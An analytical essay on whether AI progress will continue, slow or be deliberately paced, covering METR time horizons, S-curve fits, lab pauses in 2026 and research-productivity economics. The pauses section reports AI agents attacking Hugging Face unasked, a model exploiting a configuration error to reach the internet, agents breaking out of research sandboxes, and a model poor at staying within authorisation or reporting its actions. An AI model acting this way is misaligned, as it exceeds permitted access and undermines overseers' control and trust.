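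The 89-day figure is uncertain, because people chose 2024 as the starting point after they had seen the faster growth, and starting that late leaves few models to fit a trend to. The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means tenfold growth a year instead of 17-fold. In March METR corrected a modelling error and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer than those in the table.

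The two measures show quite similar changes of pace. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five ECI points, so 8 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year to a doubling every four months. METR has also looked beyond programming, and its *Featured Research* reports growth broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving.

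### Where METR's tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which the model starts to fail. The best models now succeed on so many of the longest tasks that too few difficult ones remain to locate their limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next large model, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval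 from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The top of the Mythos interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of nearly a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the five-hour horizon of November 2025 had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about 10 hours by April 2026, compared with about 15 hours if it had doubled every 89 days. Both values lie inside the interval, so the Mythos result can't show which trend is right. Commentators who took it as proof of an acceleration read too much into it.

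Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's tasks are still hard enough if the bar is 80 percent success or higher. Raising the bar to 80 percent cuts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from nearly five hours to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A higher bar would keep the existing tasks useful for longer, but the 80 percent horizon depends more on the shape of the curve that METR fits.

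Saturation can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose that a model's capability rises by the same amount every year, and that its score on a test follows the S-shaped curve behind the ECI. Starting from 50 percent, its score might go to 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though the model is improving at a constant rate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to $250 billion, and concludes that returns are diminishing. They may be, but MMLU can't show it because the best models already answer most of its questions correctly.

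### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading developers were gaining less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. People who used models for everyday tasks had some reason to agree, because most of the recent improvement had been in mathematics, science and programming.

That same month Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which the best models solved about 2 percent of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would resist AI for at least several years. In December OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it solved 25 percent. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, commented that "AI has hit a wall, and smashed it through", according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*.

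The improvement continued on other measures. By METR's estimates, o1 could do tasks that take people about 40 minutes in December 2024, and eight months later GPT-5 could do tasks that take them about three hours. The best score on the ECI has risen about 25 points since o1, 1.5 times as much as it rose between GPT-4 and o1.

The reports of late 2024 that pretraining was yielding diminishing returns may well have been right. But their readers were wrong to treat this as a limit on AI progress as a whole, because developers had only just begun to train models to reason. This is a good reason to distrust other arguments that infer a general limit from diminishing returns to one method.

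The record of failed plateau announcements is a weak reason to expect the trend to last. Every such announcement will be wrong until a plateau arrives, so the record would look the same whether the plateau was one year away or twenty. There have also been only a few major changes of method since 2019, which is a small sample for judging whether another will arrive in time to sustain the trend.

### Why some expect the trend to steepen

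Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes where this could lead. In it, models would by now be doing software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Amodei and the group both expect research effort to grow along with capability, since better models can do more of the research.

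There was little evidence for this in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and its gains may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration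 today, though it is quite unsure.

Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. But the 1.9 is more uncertain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR also cautions that the index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

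Part of Anthropic's acceleration also came from catching up with the leaders, which a company can do only once. Outsiders can't check the rest of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

METR's findings are still some evidence, because METR had access to scores for unreleased models, which the public index leaves out and which made the acceleration look larger. It also saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, although its view of these limits changed several times. Google's experience seems to differ, since its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The evidence for steepening is therefore fairly good for one company but weak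 for the industry as a whole.

### An S-curve through the same points

Many technologies improve exponentially at first and then level off, so that a graph of their progress looks like an S. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit such a curve as well as they fit an exponential. They took the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the equation

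time horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how quickly the horizon approaches it, and δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve is steepest at its turning point, where the horizon has reached half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its turning point was far in the future.

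Such different answers are possible because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. When x is far below zero, the bottom of the fraction is close to one, so σ(x) is close to eˣ. The S-curve falls below the matching exponential by the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10 percent of the ceiling it is 10 percent lower. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the turning point, and METR's estimates often change by about that much with the choice of tasks. Until then, a low, close ceiling and a high, distant one fit the data about equally well.

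A good fit to past data is weak evidence for either side. METR's exponential has an R² of 0.98, but an S-curve that hasn't yet reached its turning point would produce almost the same value. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. In minutes, a 20 percent error gives a squared error of 576 for a two-hour horizon and only 0.04 for a one-minute horizon. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the S-curve has an extra parameter to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and describe a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

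Results from later models show that the simple S-curve was wrong, even allowing for the large uncertainty in METR's estimates. If the curve had reached half its ceiling in June 2025, the ceiling would be about six hours at most, because GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about three hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the interval went as low as 5. For Mythos Preview, even the bottom of the interval, 8.5 hours, is above the ceiling.

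Ge and colleagues also offer a more careful model, in which capability is the product of what an AI can do without reasoning and how much reasoning adds. Each part follows its own S-curve. The fitted turning point for the first is 21 November 2024, the same month as the reports about a wall, and for reasoning it is 6 June 2026. The model's curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

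METR's time horizons can't test this version, because they became unreliable before the point where the two forecasts diverge. The ECI offers some evidence, because it rises in step with the logarithm of the time horizon and so should climb more slowly as an S-curve approaches its ceiling. By the turning point, the percentage growth of the reasoning part should have fallen to half its initial rate. But GPT-6 Astra, released three months after the turning point, fits a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The ECI shows no slowdown so far, but a few months is too short a period to test this well.

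The model's general argument holds up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues show that several S-curves multiplied together, each taking off as the last one levels off, can look like a single exponential for a long time. Growth ends when no new curve begins. People who expect the trend to hold are in effect betting that developers will find another improvement as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether this will happen, and that judging it takes knowledge of the field.

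### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are neater than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require a model to use a limited resource efficiently. Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies could tell how much these differences mattered.

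In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates for tasks that its own researchers had handed to AI agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. In November an update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, extended the figures to October:

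| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The writer Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares such data with extrapolations from benchmarks. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period, on tasks of about 9 minutes. Time horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. By his estimates, the time horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

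Some of the gap arises because METR's human times are up to ten times as long as an expert would need, while OpenAI's classifier presumably estimates something closer to the expert's time. If the difference were a full factor of ten, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to about 3-fold and 4-fold, which is two doublings or less. Naam knows about this difference and is right that it doesn't close the whole gap.

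The 80 percent bar accounts for more. Agents fail at some real tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool. If 15 percent of requests are impossible for such reasons, an agent must succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With a success curve as steep as OpenAI's March figures suggest, that alone would make the 80 percent horizon a quarter as long. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and reports that other reasonable adjustments don't change his conclusions much. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the requests were really impossible.

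His claim that the gap is widening matters more for the trend, because it would mean that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmarks. A constant gap only causes a delay. For a factor of 100, the delay is about seven doublings, or a little over two years if each doubling takes four months.

OpenAI's figures give a mixed answer. A rough calculation puts the middle of each range at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month:

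| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents improved almost as quickly as METR's recent trend at 50 percent success but, as Naam found, barely improved at 80 percent. The 80 percent values are much less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Still, the pattern makes sense if the models are getting better at long tasks but still fail for reasons unrelated to length.

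Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. OpenAI warned that this may account for part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures overstate progress if researchers learned which requests work, but understate it if they trusted better models with harder or vaguer work. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

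Naam's essay is strong evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over to AI. It is much weaker evidence that capabilities are slowing, since the success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The widening gap he reports comes from one company over five months, and Google's data cover only a single period, so they can't show a trend.

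### The AI100 panel on scaling

Every five years, a panel of experts assesses the field for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The third report, published on 10 November 2026, is by a panel of 12 chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The panel credits scaling, meaning more compute and more data, with the main advances of the past five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel also finds that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much.

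The panel agrees with much of the argument that data and cost will limit compute growth, but it doesn't forecast a plateau. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. That would be another change of method, and the trend has continued through such changes before. Citing the report as evidence that AI progress is about to stop repeats the mistake people made in late 2024.

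The panel also found that "AI is not yet paying its way", since its effects don't appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This finding is about AI's usefulness, not its capabilities, though the lack of visible returns could affect capabilities later if investors lose patience.

METR's November findings partly contradict the panel, since METR saw no shortage of data or compute at Anthropic that would seriously hold back progress over the next year. METR had access to internal figures that an outside panel normally lacks, but it studied only one company and looked only a year ahead, so the panel may still be right about a longer period. Giving models more time to reason wouldn't resolve the panel's concern about cost. Of the changes the panel expects, better algorithms and smaller models are the ones that could keep the trend going if the supply of compute grows more slowly.

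## The case that developers or governments will slow AI on purpose

AI progress could also slow because developers or governments choose to slow it, even while money, chips and ideas are available. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training runs and releases for safety reasons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law to restrain the whole industry. People who expect a deliberate slowdown think such decisions will slow progress before a shortage of compute or data does.

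### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI down. One was that recursive self-improvement had sped up AI progress since the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

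He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators such as METR the same access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay links to an open letter by industry employees about pacing.

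Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about what could go wrong.

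*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which appeared on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would affect the pace of progress directly:

- A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend it.
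- A power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This has no fixed length, so it could hold a model back for years.

Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

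### Pauses and delays in 2026

| Dates | Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | about 4 months |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September–17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra replaced | 7 weeks |
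| November–January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | at least 6 weeks |

OpenAI's first pause, after the Hugging Face attack, covered only reinforcement learning aimed at deployment (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The second began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company fixed the flaws and resumed training with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

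OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at keeping to what users had authorised or at reporting what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to better align the model with human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. It has also postponed some releases and the full internal use of one advanced model, but smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training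 by six weeks*.

Outsiders can't check the length of this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay and believes it is real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle verify such claims, but Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

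### Rivals and governments

Companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

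Commercial pressure makes a long unilateral pause unlikely. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing to mean that the company will let evaluators in but won't otherwise slow down unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Amodei could, without contradiction, want a law that stops everyone from taking recursive self-improvement too far, but the filing gives little reason to expect Anthropic to hold back for long without one.

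Investors might tolerate a slower pace better than this suggests. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went to paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Slower development could therefore raise profits, especially if competitors also slow down, since customers can otherwise switch to a better model.

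The US government has refused to make developers slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomed the accord because it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

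Competition with China is the main argument against a national slowdown. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If so, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If he is right, the United States could slow down for longer without being overtaken, but Washington would still have to want a slowdown.

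### What a pause costs

The leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows how many points the frontier would lose if all progress stopped for the length of each measure:

| Measure | Length | Loss in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 1.7 |
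| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60–90 days | 2.5–3.7 each time |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1–2 years | 15–30 |

A six-week halt would lower one year's gain from 15 points to about 13.3. Estimates of the current trend already differ by more than that. The same halt would make METR's time horizon about 21 percent shorter than it would otherwise be, which is well within METR's margin of error.

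The actual loss is smaller because new chips keep arriving and researchers keep improving their methods. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a third in six weeks, so a run that starts in January could use a third more than one that started in November. The model would come out late, but about as capable as the trend predicts for its new release date. Anthropic would lose more if the delay also held up later models, or if the employees it moved to security would otherwise have been improving capabilities.

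Competition further limits how much one company's slowdown affects the frontier trend, because the trend follows the best model from any company. If the leader stops completely and its closest rival, three months behind, keeps up its pace, the frontier loses less than four points, however long the leader stays out.

The waiting period is harder to assess. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do, calculates how much time the waits would add. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a loss of control, six waits of 14 days add only 84 days. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two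 he wants. Both results assume that research stops during each wait, but people could continue it with older models, so the delay would be shorter.

A waiting period matters more as AI research speeds up. If each generation needed help from the one before it, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year. It could stretch a six-month cycle to nine months, reducing progress from 15 points a year to 10, or a one-month cycle to four months, cutting the pace by three quarters. So the rule would do more to prevent a sudden acceleration than to slow the present trend.

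Slowing AI progress for years would take a rule that lowers the growth rate itself and applies to all the leading developers, such as a cap on training compute. If compute stopped growing but algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the ECI would gain about 6.6 points a year, or 44 percent of its recent pace, assuming it rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. After five years the best models would be 42 points below the old trend. Limits on chip production could have a similar effect, as could local opposition to data centres if it became widespread enough. For any of these to keep progress slow, Chinese developers would have to accept the same limits or lack the chips to take the lead.

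Nothing companies or governments did in 2026 comes close to this. The strongest reason to expect more is that several of the pauses followed incidents, and a much more harmful incident could increase political support for slowing AI. But that is a forecast of how governments would react, which the trend data can't test.

### Telling a pause from a technical limit

A deliberate pause and a technical limit can both flatten the scores of released models for a while. The two may be hard to tell apart because the 2026 pauses fall close to predicted slowdowns. The more careful model by Ge and colleagues predicted that capabilities would begin to level off in July 2026, a month before OpenAI's first pause. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, when Anthropic's delayed model would probably come out. If scores flatten in either period, people who predicted a limit can claim they were right, and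 their critics can blame the pauses.

When a company withholds a finished model, progress can look flat to the public even while capabilities are still rising inside the company. If Anthropic had been the only company at the frontier, holding back Mythos for four months could have hidden about five points of progress. Scores from unreleased models, like those METR saw at Anthropic, would show this hidden progress. Zvi reports that OpenAI has proposed another measure for pacing, the perplexity of its base models (how poorly they predict text).

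Results from other developers also help distinguish a deliberate pause from a technical limit. If one company pauses, its rivals can keep improving, but a general technical limit should slow them all. After a short pause, the next models should return to near the old trend, because compute and research have accumulated in the meantime. If models have reached a technical limit, they should stay below that trend.

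A company could also describe a disappointing training run as a safety delay. This seems unlikely in Anthropic's case, since METR tentatively expected no serious technical obstacle there in the coming year.

Forecasters can avoid much of the ambiguity by stating in advance whether their predictions assume that nobody slows AI on purpose. They can also limit how much of a missed forecast they attribute to a pause. If someone predicts a gain of 15 points in 2027 and the index rises by only 8, a six-week halt explains less than two of the seven missing points.

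## What studies of research productivity found, and whether it applies to AI

AI progress could slow even if nobody holds it back, because the same amount of research may produce smaller gains as a field matures. People who expect this usually cite economists. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reported that research productivity had fallen sharply in every field it examined. Its best-known result is that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at the same pace throughout that period, so falling research productivity does not necessarily mean that AI progress will slow.

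### How the study counted effort and output

The study starts from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured the growth rate and the number of researchers, then divided one by the other to get research productivity.

In most cases the "effective number of researchers" is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by a typical researcher's wage. In an example from Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry spent $20 million in 1950, when scientists earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earned $80,000, so it had 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money went on equipment, the industry employed only 500 scientists, and the equipment counts as the 500 others that the same money could have hired. The measure also partly adjusts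 for talent, since less able researchers should earn less and so add less to spending.

The measure of output differs from field to field:

| Technology | Measure of output | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | transistors per chip, growing 35% a year | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| US crops, 1969–2009 | yields, growing about 1.5% a year | 6- to 24-fold | roughly as large as the growth in effort |
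| Medicine | years of life saved from cancers and heart disease | varies by disease | 1.2- to 25-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | total factor productivity | about 20-fold | 41-fold |

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting scientific articles and clinical trials instead of dividing spending by wages. For the whole economy, they used national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes books, music and films. Productivity growth roughly halved over the period, so research productivity fell by about twice as much as effort rose.

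They also looked at publicly traded companies, measuring research output by growth in sales, employment, market value and sales per worker. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), Stanford's summary of an earlier version, reports that research productivity fell at more than 85 percent of the firms, by about 10 percent a year on average. This is weaker evidence, because a firm's sales can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to research. Clancy gives the example of a company that enters a larger market with the same technology.

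### Eighteen times the researchers, and no slowdown

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, productivity that year was 35 ÷ 1 = 35. By 2014 effort had risen to 18, so productivity was 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9. Because the growth rate never changed, the 18-fold fall in productivity came entirely from the rise in effort.

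The idea production function allows a rough estimate of how much chip density would have risen without the extra researchers. Research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, while chip density grew about 35 percent a year, so the return to research was 35 ÷ 6.7, or about 5.2. If doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress at any given moment (λ = 1), β is about 0.19. With effort frozen at its 1971 level, chip density would then have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold, and its doubling time would have lengthened gradually from two years to nearly eight.

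The size of the fall in research productivity says little about a field's prospects. Research productivity fell at similar yearly rates in chips and crops, but researchers got far more from each increase in effort in chips:

| | Growth in technology, per year | Growth in research effort, per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4.5–7.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
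| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.3 |

In an early draft of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) suggested that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast. More research uses up the easier improvements sooner.

Doubling times are easier to use for forecasting. In a steady state, the doubling time of a technology equals the doubling time of research effort divided by the return to that effort. Research effort in chips doubled about every ten years, and dividing by a return of 5.2 gives the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. If effort had doubled only every twenty years, chip density would eventually have doubled every four years. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

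Falling research productivity therefore leads to a slowdown only if research effort stops growing fast enough to make up for it. Anyone who cites the study to argue that AI progress will slow down also needs a reason to expect slower growth in the number of researchers, experimental compute or AI systems that do research. Limits on money and chips could be such a reason, but the study does not cover them.

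### What counts as an idea, and who counts as a researcher

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on assuming that each idea improves a technology by a fixed percentage. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year with 18 times the researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the study, also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

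For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life gained instead of using percentages, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. They kept percentages for crop yields, which had also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues complain that choosing a unit to match past progress makes the output of ideas nearly constant by construction, so research productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

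Clancy illustrates the disagreement with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. From a starting yield of 100 bushels, annual growth therefore slowed from 1.5 percent to about 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would say ideas had become harder to find, while their critics would point out that the same research effort kept producing the same gain in bushels.

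In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit, but say they were testing whether constant research effort can sustain exponential growth. If even linear growth takes more and more research, exponential growth must be harder still. This is a good reply, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit of an idea doesn't matter for that narrower question. It is also the question that matters for AI when someone extends an exponential trend. The original study by Bloom and his co-authors gives much less support to the broader claim that people are running out of ideas.

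The same choice of units arises in AI. If research effort tripled every year and METR's time horizon doubled every four months, each unit of effort would produce a third as many doublings as the year before, but would add about 2.7 times as many minutes to the time horizon.

The 18-fold figure also depends on whose research counts. The 2017 draft put the increase at more than 75-fold. Bloom and colleagues' own alternative, which excludes research on things other than semiconductors, gives 8-fold. The blog Nintil notes that Intel dominates the result, and asks whether ideas became harder to find or some companies became worse at finding them. Guzey and colleagues get from 8-fold to a halving of effort with three more assumptions:

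- Only half of semiconductor research in 2014 still aimed at packing more transistors onto chips.
- The most talented people had moved to fields such as software, leaving researchers who produced a quarter as many ideas each.
- Large, ageing companies made it twice as hard to turn ideas into products.

Bloom and colleagues include the case of constant research effort as a test of robustness, but they don't believe that effort really stayed constant. They ask whether anyone thinks the world had as many researchers of equal quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. The direction of their result therefore seems safe, but its size depends on how effort is counted. The return to research is 7.2 if effort grew 8-fold and 3.5 if it grew 75-fold. Counting decisions alone can therefore change the answer by a factor of two, even in a field with an unusually clear measure of output.

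### New fields and unsold inventions

Research productivity could fall within every technology without falling overall if researchers keep opening new fields. Bloom and colleagues checked this with total factor productivity, which should include gains from new technologies. Guzey and colleagues consider total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation. In the US, it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled.

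Medicine is a better test of whether new methods restore research productivity, because the benefits of antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy can all be measured in years of life saved. As Clancy explains, Bloom and colleagues still found that each year of life saved took more research over time. This is some evidence that new methods don't automatically restore research productivity. In AI, the shift from larger pretraining runs to reasoning models kept capabilities rising, but developers also greatly increased their research effort over the same period.

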